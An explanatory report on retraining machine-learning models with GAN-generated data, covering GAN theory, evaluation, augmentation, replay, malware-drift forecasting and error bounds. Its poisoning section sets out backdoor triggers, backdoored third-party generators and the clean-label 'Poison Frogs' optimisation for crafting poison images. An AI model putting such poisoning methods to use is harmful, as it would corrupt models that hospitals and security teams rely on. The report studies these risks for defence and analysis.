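# Retraining models on GAN-generated data and its security risks

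## What a GAN is and how its output reaches a retrained model

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning system that learns to imitate a dataset. After training on photographs of faces or on hospital charts, it produces new faces or charts that resemble the originals and, ideally, copy none of them. This output is called synthetic data because it is drawn from a model instead of recorded from the world. Developers use it for retraining, which means updating an existing model on a new or enlarged dataset. It helps when real records are scarce, when privacy rules prevent developers from sharing them, or when one kind of example is too rare for a model to learn.

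Generators make mistakes, and a model trained on their samples learns those mistakes. An attacker can also tamper with the data at several points in the process, sometimes with almost no effect on the retrained model's overall accuracy.

### Two networks and one objective

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method, which trains two neural networks against each other. The generator, $G$, takes in a list of random numbers $z$ and turns it into a sample $G(z)$, say an image. The discriminator, $D$, takes in one item $x$, real or generated, and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the item came from the real data. The paper compares the pair to counterfeiters and police, each side improving because the other does. Training aims for $\min_G \max_D V(D,G)$, where the objective $V(D,G)$ is the sum of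 two terms:

$$V_{\text{real}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] \qquad \text{and} \qquad V_{\text{generated}} = \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The first term averages $\log D(x)$ over real items and reaches its maximum, zero, when the discriminator gives every real item a 1. The second term averages over random draws of $z$ and reaches zero when the discriminator gives every generated sample a 0. Training adjusts the discriminator to increase the sum and the generator to decrease it. The generator does not affect the first term, so it can decrease the sum only by making samples that the discriminator scores higher.

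In practice, training alternates between one or more discriminator steps and one generator step. Early on, the samples are so crude that the discriminator rejects nearly all of them, and the second term becomes almost flat, leaving the generator little to learn from. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest training the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has the same end point but gives much stronger gradients.

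That end point has an exact description. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$ are the distributions of real and generated items. An item three times as common in the real data as among the samples would score 0.75. Putting $D^*$ back into the objective gives $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is zero only when they match. So the generator does best by reproducing the data distribution exactly, at which point the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. Real GANs have neither.

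The symbol $p_{\text{data}}$ matters most for security. It is meant to represent the distribution of real-world data, but the training program reads only a folder of files. The generator's loss falls as its output matches the contents of that folder, including any planted records.

### Samples made to order

The original GAN gives its user no control over which kind of sample it generates. *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (Mirza and Osindero, 2014) adds this control by feeding a label $y$, such as the class of a digit, to both networks. The objective stays the same except that $D(x)$ becomes $D(x|y)$ and $G(z)$ becomes $G(z|y)$. Because the discriminator also receives the label, it can learn to reject a perfectly drawn 3 labeled as a 7, which pushes the generator to produce samples that match their labels. Mirza and Osindero tested the model on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten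 digits, and it generated the digit that each label specified. It scored worse than the original GAN on a rough estimate of how well the samples fit held-out digits (132 against 225, where higher is better), and they presented it as a proof of concept.

Retraining depends heavily on this extension because a classifier needs labelled examples, and a conditional GAN can generate them in any mix of classes. A developer with too few scans of a rare disease can generate a thousand more. But the label on a generated scan is only the class the developer requested, and nobody has checked that the scan shows the disease.

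### Mode collapse

A characteristic failure of GANs is mode collapse, in which the generator does not reproduce some kinds of example in its training data. Goodfellow and colleagues described it in 2014 as "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator maps too many values of $z$ to the same output.

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) explains why a generator can fail to cover all of the real data. The ordinary objective only trains the discriminator to separate real items from generated ones. If a single boundary is enough to do that, the generator can lower its loss by moving all its samples just across the boundary, and the objective gives it no incentive to spread them over the rest of the data. The paper instead uses an objective that scores each generated sample relative to a real one, which in effect keeps a boundary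 near every real item. It also adds two penalties that stop the discriminator's output from changing too steeply around real items and around generated ones.

They tested this on a version of MNIST with 1,000 equally common combinations of digits, where a separate classifier can count how many combinations a generator produces. With both penalties, a small network produced 693 combinations under the ordinary loss and all 1,000 under the paired loss. With only the penalty on real items, training broke down under either loss. Among full-size models, DCGAN, a design from 2015, produced 99 combinations and the widely used StyleGAN2 produced 940, while their own R3GAN produced all 1,000 in nearly equal proportions. This is good evidence that mode collapse can be fixed when all the combinations are equally common, but the examples people most want from a generator are usually the rare ones.

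### Measuring the samples

The standard score for generated images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. They passed the real images and 50,000 generated ones through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and recorded the activations of a late layer. Each set of activations has a mean ($m_w$ for real, $m$ for generated) and a covariance matrix ($C_w$ and $C$), and the squared distance is

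$$d^2 = \|m - m_w\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2(CC_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID means the generated images are closer to the real ones. Adding blur, noise or black rectangles to real photographs steadily raised the score, so it does track visible damage. But it compares only averages and spreads, and it can rank generators wrongly for retraining. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the GAN StyleGAN-XL has a slightly better FID than R3GAN (1.85 against 1.96), yet Huang and colleagues report that it covers less of the real data, with a recall of 0.47 against 0.57. StyleGAN-XL's lower FID probably comes partly from its discriminator, which is built on a classifier trained on ImageNet, the same photo collection used to train Inception.

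FID is also used to compare GANs with diffusion models, their main alternative for generating images. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it step by step, which takes tens to hundreds of passes through a network, while a GAN takes one. On face photographs at 256 by 256 pixels, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2 and 4.98 for a diffusion model using 200 passes. However, R3GAN's coverage of the data was generally similar to that of diffusion models or slightly worse, and Huang and colleagues had not tried it on high-resolution ImageNet or large text-to-image tasks. GANs are still used where data are scarce. For example, *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses R3GAN to generate images of embryos.

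FID works only for images. *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs* (Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch, 2017) proposed a test for any labelled data, called "train on synthetic, test on real". The test splits the real data into two parts and trains the GAN on one. The GAN then generates a labelled dataset, and a classifier trained only on that dataset is scored on the other part of the real data. With three MNIST digits, the classifier's accuracy was 0.975, compared with 0.991 for one trained on real digits.

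The reverse test, training on real data and testing on synthetic data, gave 0.988, but it is less informative. If the generator draws only one style of 2, a classifier trained on real digits will still recognise that style, so the generator passes. A classifier trained only on the generator's output will do poorly on 2s written in other styles, which lowers its score on real data.

### From patient records to a retrained classifier

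Hyland and colleagues ran the same test on intensive-care data, and their experiment covers the first half of the pipeline discussed in the rest of this report. They started with real records from 17,693 patients, which tracked oxygen saturation, heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure every fifteen minutes for the first four hours of a stay. Each record carried seven yes-or-no labels, such as whether oxygen saturation would fall below 95% in the following hour. They trained a conditional GAN on these records, then fed it labels from the real data to generate new patient records. Finally, they trained a classifier on the generated records. This classifier is the downstream model, the one that somebody will use.

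The warning models trained on synthetic data worked, but less well than those trained on real data. They were scored by the area under the precision–recall curve, which weighs false alarms against missed cases and is 1 for a perfect model. The oxygen warning fell from 0.91 with real training data to 0.66 with synthetic, where guessing would score 0.16. The largest loss, from 0.86 to 0.42, was for high blood pressure, the rarest of the seven events. The second-largest was for fast breathing, the second rarest. The synthetic-data scores are somewhat inflated, because Hyland and colleagues saved a synthetic dataset every 50 rounds of training and kept the one that did best on three of the seven tasks.

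From here on the hospital is imaginary. It already has a warning system, trained on its own patients, and it wants a better one. It mixes the generated patients with its real ones, retrains the classifier on the mixture, and installs the result on the ward. New patients arrive, their monitors produce new records, and after a year the hospital adds those records to the pile and starts again. Things can go wrong at four places:

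1. The records the generator learns from. Whoever can add or alter real records before training influences what the generator imitates.
2. The generator itself. Training a large one is expensive (StyleGAN took up to 40 days of GPU time), so, as Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, point out, many firms will download a ready-made generator from a third party, who may have hidden a backdoor in it.
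3. Samples or ratings from outside. The hospital might accept synthetic patients from a partner, or ask outsiders to rate which samples look realistic and keep the favourites.
4. The generator's honest errors, which need no attacker at all. The weak blood-pressure warning is a likely case.

### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Poisoning is deliberate tampering with training data to change what a model learns. The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts such attacks by their aim. Some do general damage. In an early case, attackers wrote spam full of words from legitimate mail, and a spam filter trained on it began to block real messages. General damage usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. Targeted attacks change the model's answers on only a few chosen inputs, so they are much harder to notice.

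A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present in the input. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The classifier learned to assign that class to any image with the patch. The attacker therefore needs access to both the training data and the input at the time of use.

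Wrong labels are something a careful reviewer can catch. A clean-label attack leaves every label looking correct. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, built one for a classifier that tells dogs from fish. The attacker picks a target $t$, for instance one particular photograph of a fish, and an ordinary picture $b$ of a dog, and computes a poison image

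$$p = \arg\min_x \|f(x) - f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\|x - b\|_2^2$$

Here $f$ is the network's internal representation just before its final layer. The first term pulls the poison's representation towards the fish's, and the second, weighted by $\beta$, keeps the poison looking like the dog to a human. A reviewer therefore correctly labels it "dog". Retraining then shifts the decision boundary to put the poison on the dog side, and the fish ends up there too because its representation is close to the poison's.

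One such image was enough in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target, while overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2% from 99.5%. The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the network's weights. Only the final layer was retrained, and it could fit every training image because it had more weights (2,048) than there were images (1,801). When all the layers were retrained, Shafahi and colleagues needed about 50 poison images for each target and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

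The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. The dog-and-fish attack has no trigger, so its 100% is the share of targets on which the attack succeeded. Either figure means little without the model's accuracy on clean data, because an attack that severely lowers that accuracy is easy to notice.

### Two kinds of drift, two kinds of collapse

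A retrained model can also fail because of concept drift, a change in the world that makes a deployed model's training data out of date. Suppose earlier patients at the hospital breathed faster when they lost oxygen, but patients with a new virus don't, so the old warning system misses them. Retraining on fresh records fixes this, but it also gives an attacker a chance to corrupt the new data. NIST describes attack detectors in industrial plants that operators retrain regularly because normal signals change over time. An attacker who feeds in false sensor readings during retraining can train the detector to ignore a real attack later.

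Synthetic drift occurs when the generator's errors make the training data differ from the real world, even though the world hasn't changed. When Hyland and colleagues trained a version of their generator with extra noise to protect privacy, it produced more extreme readings than the real patients had. A classifier trained on those samples would learn from data that makes patients look sicker than the ones it monitors. On the ward, synthetic drift can look the same as drift caused by real changes, because both make the warning system perform worse. Drawing more samples from the same generator fixes neither problem and may make synthetic drift worse.

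Mode collapse and model collapse are easy to confuse. Mode collapse can happen in a single GAN on its first training run, even with entirely real data. For example, a digit generator might never draw a 7. Model collapse is the loss of quality or diversity over several rounds of training models on the output of earlier models. If each new digit generator trains on samples from the previous one, and unusual handwriting gets a little rarer every time, eventually only the most common way of writing each digit is left.

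## How GANs are used for retraining, and what one round gains or loses

Model collapse takes several rounds of retraining, but many uses of GANs involve only one, and it isn't obvious why even one should help. Everything a generator can reveal about the world comes from its training files, and its samples depend only on those files and some random numbers. Write $W$ for the state of the world, $X$ for the real dataset and $\tilde{X}$ for samples from a generator trained on $X$. Then

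$$I(W; X, \tilde{X}) = I(W; X)$$

where $I$ measures how much the data reveal about the world. Somebody who already has $X$ gets no new information by adding $\tilde{X}$.

Retraining can still help for several reasons. The generator may have trained on data besides $X$. Its design may build in a useful assumption that the downstream model lacks. The samples can change how much weight each class gets in training. And the person doing the retraining may not have $X$, because privacy rules restrict it or it has been deleted.

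### Enlarging a small dataset

Developers have long enlarged image datasets by rotating, flipping and cropping existing pictures. *Data Augmentation Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) introduced DAGAN, which learns subtler variations from data. Its generator takes a real image and random numbers and produces another image of the same class, such as a new picture of the same person's face. The developer first trains it on a source domain, a set of classes with plenty of examples, then applies it to a target domain of new classes with only a few examples each. This works because the generator learns how pictures of one person tend to differ, and those variations also apply to people outside its training data.

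The test on faces compared a classifier trained on real photographs, with the usual rotations and crops, to one that also received DAGAN's images. Adding DAGAN's images raised accuracy from 4.5% to 12.6% with five real photographs per person, from 39.3% to 42.9% with 15, and from 58.0% to only 58.5% with 25. Going from five to 15 real photographs per person helped far more than the GAN did, raising accuracy without DAGAN's images from 4.5% to 39.3%.

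The gain is real and doesn't contradict the equation, because the source domain contains real faces that the classifier is never trained on. DAGAN transfers some of the information about lighting and pose in those faces to the new task. As the target domain grows, the classifier can learn about lighting and pose directly from it, so the benefit fades.

These are old results on small problems, but DAGAN also helped in later work by others. *Unified Adversarial Invariance* (2019) applied it to Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Adding generated characters to the training set raised a plain classifier's accuracy on real test characters. It also raised accuracy on a set of extreme generated characters, but this is weaker evidence because the same generator produced both those test images and the added training images. A trained DAGAN can be reused, and an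 attacker can hide a backdoor in one that others download.

### Filling rare classes

A large dataset often has very few examples of the class that matters, and a GAN trained only on that class would have too little to learn from. *BAGAN* (Mariani, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) instead trains on all the classes together. The method starts with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. The GAN starts from the autoencoder's weights and uses the codes to select which class to draw. It learns general features from the common classes, reuses them for the rare one, and then generates enough rare-class images to balance the dataset.

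Mariani and colleagues found that BAGAN made better images from imbalanced data than the leading GANs of 2018. But learning from common classes helps a GAN generate a rare class only as far as the classes resemble each other. Images of a rare skin cancer may share skin texture and lighting with images of common moles, but the generator can learn what makes the cancer look different only from the few images of it.

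Intrusion detection, which looks for attacks in network traffic, has the same problem with tabular data. *A Conditional Tabular GAN-Enhanced Intrusion Detection System for Rare Attacks in IoT* (2025), for example, generates extra records of rare attacks on internet-connected devices. If a training set has 990 normal records and 10 attacks, a detector that labels everything normal is 99% accurate. After the developer adds 980 synthetic attacks, the same detector scores 50% on the training set, so training now pushes it to find attacks. Including each real attack 99 times would give the same balance without a GAN, so a fair test has to compare the GAN with this kind of ordinary resampling.

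Few experiments isolate the GAN's contribution. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a review of GANs in cyber defence that has since been extended, covers 289 publications from January 2021 to June 2026. Of these, 231 reported original experiments. Most of the experiments (207) compared the new system with something else, but only 31 included an ablation, which removes one component to see what it contributed. Only 16 reported repeated runs, although GAN training depends heavily on chance. The reviewers also looked for results to combine across studies and found 150 candidate pairs that nominally used the same dataset and metric. No pair matched in both data splitting and data preparation, so the reviewers did not calculate an average effect.

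Data leakage is another worry. If a developer trains the generator before setting aside the test records, the generator learns from those records, and copies of them can end up in the training set. Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues therefore want developers to split the data first and test the detector on untouched real data. They conclude that augmentation can help on particular tasks, which seems right, but how much of the help comes from the GAN is mostly unknown.

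### Replaying old tasks

Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Lesort (2020), in *Continual Learning*, explains that training algorithms assume a fixed data distribution, so when the distribution changes, the new data overwrite what the network learned before. The simplest remedy is to keep all the old data and mix them into every later training run, but storage limits or privacy rules may prevent this.

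Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, replaced the stored data with a generator. Their system pairs the generator with a "solver", the model that does the actual task. When task $t$ arrives, training has two stages:

1. A new generator $G_t$ trains on the new task's real data mixed with samples from the old generator $G_{t-1}$.
2. A new solver $S_t$ trains on the new data with their true labels, and on samples from $G_{t-1}$ with labels supplied by the old solver $S_{t-1}$.

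*An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) gives the solver's objective as

$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_t}[\ell(S_t(x), y)] + (1-r)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G_{t-1}}[\ell(S_t(x), S_{t-1}(x))]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $p_t$ is the new task's data distribution and $r$ sets the balance between new and old. The first term rewards correct answers on the new task. The second penalises the new solver for disagreeing with the old one on generated examples. If the old solver was wrong about something, the new one learns the same error.

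In the imaginary hospital, a new virus might arrive after the hospital has deleted its older records. Retraining on the new patients alone could make the warning system lose its ability to detect the earlier illnesses. Replay would counter this by adding GAN-generated records of those illnesses to the training data. Replay can only lose information compared with keeping the old records, but it can help a great deal when they are gone.

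Replay also has an advantage over methods that protect a network's important weights from change. Suppose a network learns to separate 3s from 5s in one session and is trained on 8s in the next. Protecting its weights doesn't teach it to tell a 3 from an 8, because it is never trained on the two together. Lesort proves a version of this limitation and shows that replay avoids it by putting old and new examples side by side. In Lesort's experiments on learning a generative model one class at a time, a GAN with generative replay worked best. The image sets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, were small, but even these can be hard to learn in sequence. A variant from 2020 builds the generator into the main network and replays the network's internal representations, so the generator no longer has to produce whole images.

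The drawback is that the share of synthetic data grows with the number of tasks. For ten tasks to count equally, $r$ must be 0.1 on the tenth, so generated samples get 90% of the training weight. Each generator also learns partly from the one before it, so errors can build up over many rounds.

### Forecasting how data will change

Replay uses a generator to recreate earlier training data. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues, 2024) instead uses one to predict future malware. Most of the team worked at the antivirus company Avast, where concept drift is a daily problem because malware authors keep changing their programs to avoid detection. Detectors trained on Avast's files from July and early August 2019 caught 60% to 75% of malware in some October weeks, while those trained on September's files caught over 95%.

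Regular retraining therefore solves most of the problem, but a detector still trains on last month's malware and faces next week's. To narrow this gap, the researchers used two datasets with dates attached: a public set of a million Windows programs from 2018, called Ember, and 3.7 million files that Avast collected in the second half of 2019. The method has four steps:

1. Sort the files into periods, which are months for Ember and weeks for Avast.
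2. Train a conditional CycleGAN, a GAN that converts one kind of item into another, to turn malware from one period into malware from the next. The family of the malware serves as the label.
3. Apply the changes it has learned to recent malware. This includes applying one family's changes to another, because malware authors copy each other's techniques.
4. Retrain the detector on real files plus the forecasts, and test it on the following period.

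In step 2, the generator $G$ could ignore its input and always produce the same plausible file. The CycleGAN prevents this with a second generator, $G_b$, which maps later files' features back to earlier ones. The loss includes $\|z - G_b(G(z))\|_1$, the difference between an earlier file's features $z$ and the version $G_b$ reconstructs from $G(z)$. If $G$ ignores its input, $G_b$ cannot reconstruct $z$, so the loss stays high.

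The experiment compared retraining on the GAN's forecasts with ordinary regular retraining. It also included an upper bound, a detector trained on some real malware from the test period, which would be impossible in practice. With thresholds set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the forecasts raised the share of malware detected by an average of 1.3 percentage points on Ember and 3.2 on Avast's files, compared with ordinary retraining. The upper bound was 5.9 and 7 points above ordinary retraining, so the GAN captured about a fifth of the possible gain on Ember and nearly half on Avast's files. Its largest gain in a single week was 13 points.

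The researchers also tried adversarial training, which alters each real sample in the direction that best fools the current detector. In batches of the same make-up, this lowered average detection by 0.6 points on Ember and raised it by 0.6 points on Avast's files. The GAN samples therefore probably helped because of the pattern of change the GAN had learned, rather than simply because they were altered malware. The detector's own training doesn't extract that pattern because it treats all its files as a single group.

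The experiment was designed so that forecasting could help. It covered only the 21 malware families in each dataset that had changed the most, and 100 of the 2,381 available features. On all of Avast's malware, the floor and the ceiling were close, which left little room to improve. In the last test week, the forecasting detector raised about three times as many false alarms as the ordinary one. The researchers did most of the work in 2022 and published it in 2024.

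Research of this kind is rare. In Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues' review, 10 of the 289 publications deal mainly with unknown threats and concept drift, compared with 43 on data scarcity and class imbalance. Another 196 name no specific threat. Only 2 deal mainly with poisoning, although more mention it. That is surprisingly few, because a detector that retrains every week on incoming files is training on material that attackers send it. The counts are incomplete because the reviewers could not obtain another 410 reports they had sought, but those reports would have to be very unusual to change the overall pattern.

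A GAN can also help with drift without contributing any training data. *DriftGAN* (Fellicious, Julka and colleagues, 2024) uses the discriminator to detect drift. The discriminator learns to recognise each distribution that the data have followed so far, plus a catch-all class for anything new. When a whole batch of incoming records matches a distribution other than the current one, the system reports drift. If the batch matches an earlier period, such as last winter's shopping habits, the system retrains the classifier with stored real data from that period. DriftGAN did better than existing methods on most of the datasets tested. Because the stored records are real, they can't carry a generator's errors into the classifier, but the method requires permission to keep them.

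### Standing in for private tables

Banks, insurers and hospitals hold much of their data in tables they can't share. A synthetic table lets outsiders train models without seeing the original. Tables are hard for a GAN to model, though, because they mix numbers with categories, and some categories are very rare. Lei Xu and colleagues addressed both problems with CTGAN in *Modeling Tabular data using Conditional GAN* (2019).

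Earlier models scaled each column of numbers to between −1 and 1. Suppose an insurer has many claims of a few hundred dollars, some around \$20,000, and a largest claim of \$40,000. Claims of \$200 and \$400 become −0.99 and −0.98, almost the same number. CTGAN instead describes the column as a mixture of several bell curves, where curve $k$ has mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$. It records each value $x$ as the curve it belongs to and its position within that curve, $(x-\mu_k)/4\sigma_k$. If the large claims have a mean of \$20,000 and a standard deviation of \$4,000, a claim of \$24,000 becomes "large, 0.25". The small claims have their own scale, so \$200 and \$400 are now far apart.

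To handle rare categories, CTGAN randomly picks a column and one of its values before each training step, such as "flood" in the "cause of claim" column. *Generative Synthesis of Insurance Datasets* (2019) explains that this choice specifies the kind of row the generator should make and selects which real rows the discriminator receives. Flood claims then appear in training much more often than they do in the table. CTGAN's discriminator also evaluates several rows at once, a technique called PacGAN. A generator that keeps repeating one good row can fool a discriminator that evaluates rows one at a time, but the repetition is obvious in a group.

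According to *Tabular GANs for uneven distribution* (2020), CTGAN outperformed earlier methods on simulated and real tables, and later GANs mostly keep its way of preparing the data. *A Comparative Study of Open-Source Libraries for Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025) still used CTGAN as one of two models for comparing software packages that generate tables.

Generator errors do the most damage when a user receives only the synthetic table and trains on nothing else. The loss can be large, as when the score of Hyland and colleagues' oxygen warning fell from 0.91 to 0.66. A synthetic table also doesn't guarantee privacy, because a generator can memorise records. Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues accept a privacy claim only if it comes with a direct test for leaks or a formal guarantee. Researchers have also attacked CTGAN by poisoning the table it learns from.

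### How much a full replacement loses

In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) ran the largest test of GAN images as replacements for real ones. They applied "train on synthetic, test on real" to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes with roughly 1,000 training photographs in each. They replaced every training image with one of the same class generated by BigGAN-deep, one of the best GANs of the time. They then trained a standard classifier on the generated images and measured its accuracy on real photographs, which they called the Classification Accuracy Score.

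The classifier's first guess was right 42.65% of the time, compared with 73.09% for one trained on real photographs. The right class was among its top five guesses 65.92% of the time, compared with 91.47%. Accuracy fell for almost every class, though six improved slightly, including red fox and strawberry. For four others (balloon, paddlewheel, pencil sharpener and spatula), accuracy was zero. Those four can account for at most 0.4 of the 30 percentage points lost on first guesses, so most of the loss was spread across hundreds of classes where the samples looked fine.

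A better FID did not always mean a better classifier. VQ-VAE-2, a generator that isn't a GAN, had a much worse FID than BigGAN-deep (38.05 against 11.78), but the classifier trained on its images was much more accurate, with 54.83% of first guesses right. Ravuri and Vinyals also varied BigGAN-deep's truncation, a setting that keeps the generator's random inputs close to their average. Strong truncation makes each image cleaner but the whole set less varied. At the strongest setting tested, the classifier got only 5.11% of first guesses right. The best FID came at a setting of 1.0 and the best classifier at 1.5, where the images were more varied and the FID was worse.

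They then added generated images to the real ones instead of replacing them, and the results reversed. Heavily truncated images now did best, raising top-five accuracy by about 0.2 points from 92.97%, while more varied images lowered it. This makes sense because the real photographs already supply variety, so an added image helps most, or does least harm, if it is a clean example of its class. A developer therefore can't choose a generator to supplement real images by testing how well its images replace them, or vice versa.

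BigGAN-deep dates from 2018, and a classifier trained on images from a current GAN would probably lose less accuracy. The small gain from adding generated images to real ones may change less with a newer GAN, because real data were plentiful and the generator had trained on the same photographs as the classifier, so its images added no outside information.

### Brain scans in the training mix

Two studies from 2025 look at more practical mixtures, in which GAN-made brain scans join real ones. Both train U-Net, a network that marks the tumour in a scan pixel by pixel. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Poisoning Attacks*, had 150 real scans and 150 synthetic ones, made by a GAN that had learned from 660 pairs of scans to turn CT images into MRI images. They trained U-Net on mixtures with different synthetic shares and tested it on real scans. Their main measure was the Dice coefficient,

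$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2|\hat{Y} \cap Y|}{|\hat{Y}| + |Y|}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the set of pixels the network marks as tumour and $Y$ is the true set. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if they don't overlap. Sensitivity is the share of true tumour pixels that the network finds.

| Synthetic share | Dice (± standard deviation) | Sensitivity | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.894 ± 0.124 | 0.914 | 0.998 |
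| 16.67% | 0.865 ± 0.207 | 0.879 | 0.964 |
| 33.33% | 0.894 ± 0.072 | 0.919 | 0.998 |
| 50% | 0.857 ± 0.158 | 0.929 | 0.998 |
| 66.67% | 0.815 ± 0.246 | 0.833 | 0.998 |
| 83.33% | 0.747 ± 0.265 | 0.758 | 0.997 |

There is no clear loss in Dice score when up to a third of the training data is synthetic. The dip at 16.67% is probably noise, since the score recovers at twice that share. Above half, Dice falls steadily. At 83.33%, the network misses almost a quarter of the tumour pixels. Pixel accuracy is still 0.997 because most of a scan is background, so a hospital that tracked only pixel accuracy would not notice the problem.

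The table shows the effect of synthetic drift, not poisoning as the title suggests, because nobody tampered with the scans. The design also mixes two causes, the growing share of synthetic scans and the shrinking number of real ones. With 150 synthetic scans available, a training set that is five-sixths synthetic can contain at most 30 different real scans. Some of the decline must come from having fewer real scans, but the experiment didn't measure how much, because it had no network trained on 30 real scans alone. Compared with such a network, the synthetic scans may even have helped a little.

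*Assessment of Using Synthetic Data in Brain Tumor Segmentation* (Jahagirdar and Joshi, 2025) reported a more favourable result, using a ready-made GAN and 100 samples for each version of the training set. With 60%, 80% and 90% synthetic data, accuracy on the whole tumour was 93.2%, 91.3% and 92.7%, and overall performance was comparable to training on real data alone. Accuracy was lower on difficult parts such as the tumour core, where it was 46.7%, 37% and 46.8%.

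The two results contradict each other less than they seem to. Jahagirdar and Joshi's GAN was trained on an earlier release of the same collection that supplied their real scans, so its images may have been unusually close to the target. They also appear to have tested their synthetic-only model on synthetic scans, which is weak evidence of how it would perform on real patients. And 100 samples is a very small basis for either conclusion, as they acknowledge. The safe share of synthetic scans depends on how good the generator is, so neither study can establish a general figure.

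### A bound on the loss from one round

A short calculation makes this dependence precise. Let $P$ be the distribution of real labelled examples, $Q$ the distribution of generated ones, and $\lambda$ the synthetic share of the training data. Take any fixed model whose loss on each example lies between 0 and 1, such as 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Write $L_P$ and $L_Q$ for its average loss on real and generated examples. Its expected loss on the training mixture is

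$$L_{\text{mix}} = (1-\lambda)L_P + \lambda L_Q$$

and subtracting $L_P$ from both sides gives

$$L_{\text{mix}} - L_P = \lambda (L_Q - L_P)$$

It remains to limit $L_Q - L_P$. Hong, Hwang and colleagues (2017), in *How Generative Adversarial Networks and Their Variants Work*, describe a family of distances between distributions, each defined as the largest gap between the averages of a function under the two. If the functions may take any values between 0 and 1, this is the total variation distance, $d(P,Q)$. The model's loss is one such function, so its gap can't exceed the largest one. Therefore

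$$|L_{\text{mix}} - L_P| \le \lambda\, d(P,Q)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $d = 0.2$, the gap is at most 0.1, so a model that is right on 95% of the mixture is right on at least 85% of real examples. At this distance, the best possible discriminator would correctly identify 60% of examples, which is $(1+d)/2$, if given equal numbers of real and generated ones. A trained discriminator may be less accurate than the best possible one, so chance-level accuracy doesn't prove that the distance is small.

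The distance puts a generator's typical faults on one scale:

- Missing modes. If the generator omits kinds of example that make up 5% of the real data and reproduces the rest in proportion, $d$ is 0.05.
- Wrong labels. If the images are perfect but 10% of them carry the wrong label, $d$ is 0.10. The labels count because $P$ and $Q$ describe labelled examples.
- Artefacts. If every generated scan has a faint texture that no real scan has, $d$ is 1, and the bound says only that the gap is at most $\lambda$.

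The last case shows how loose the bound can be. A classifier may ignore the texture and lose no accuracy, or it may learn to rely on the texture, particularly if it is more common in one class, and then do badly on real scans. The distance alone isn't enough to distinguish these outcomes. The equivalent fault in security data is a record that looks normal but could not exist, such as network traffic that violates its protocol.

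The same reasoning limits how much worse retraining can make the final model. Suppose training finds the model with the lowest expected loss on the mixture. Its mixture loss is then no higher than that of the best model for real data. For either model, the real loss and the mixture loss differ by at most $\lambda d$, so the retrained model's real loss is at most $2\lambda d$ above the lowest achievable, or 0.2 in the example.

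The bound applies to expected loss, so it leaves out the error from having too few examples. With only real data, $\lambda$ is zero and the bound on the gap is zero, yet the face classifier with five photographs per person was right only 4.5% of the time because it had too few examples. DAGAN's images introduced some error of the kind the bound measures, but they reduced the error from having too little data by more. With 25 photographs per person, the two effects nearly cancelled out.

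Concept drift changes the sum as well. Let $P_{\text{old}}$ be the real data available for training and $P_{\text{new}}$ the data the model will meet. The same steps give

$$|L_{\text{mix}} - L_{\text{new}}| \le (1-\lambda)\, d(P_{\text{old}}, P_{\text{new}}) + \lambda\, d(Q, P_{\text{new}})$$

Synthetic data can now lower the bound if the generator's output is closer to next week's data than last month's real data are. Malware forecasting depends on this condition being met. Bošanský and colleagues limited the risk by using forecasts for only 64 of the 512 files in each training batch, so $\lambda$ was 0.125 and even a useless forecast could add at most 0.125 to the bound.

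All of these bounds apply to averages. Suppose 1% of the hospital's patients have a rare condition and the generator never produces it, but gets everything else right. Then $d$ is 0.01. Even a warning system trained only on synthetic patients has an average loss on real patients within 0.01 of its training loss, but it can still be wrong about every patient with the condition.

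## Drift when models are retrained on generated data again and again

A single round of retraining can add only a limited error, which depends on how far the generator's output is from real data. But if the next generator trains on that output, it reproduces those errors and adds its own, then passes both on to the generator after it. Researchers call this a self-consuming loop, and the damage it can cause is called model collapse.

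### A Gaussian that learns from itself

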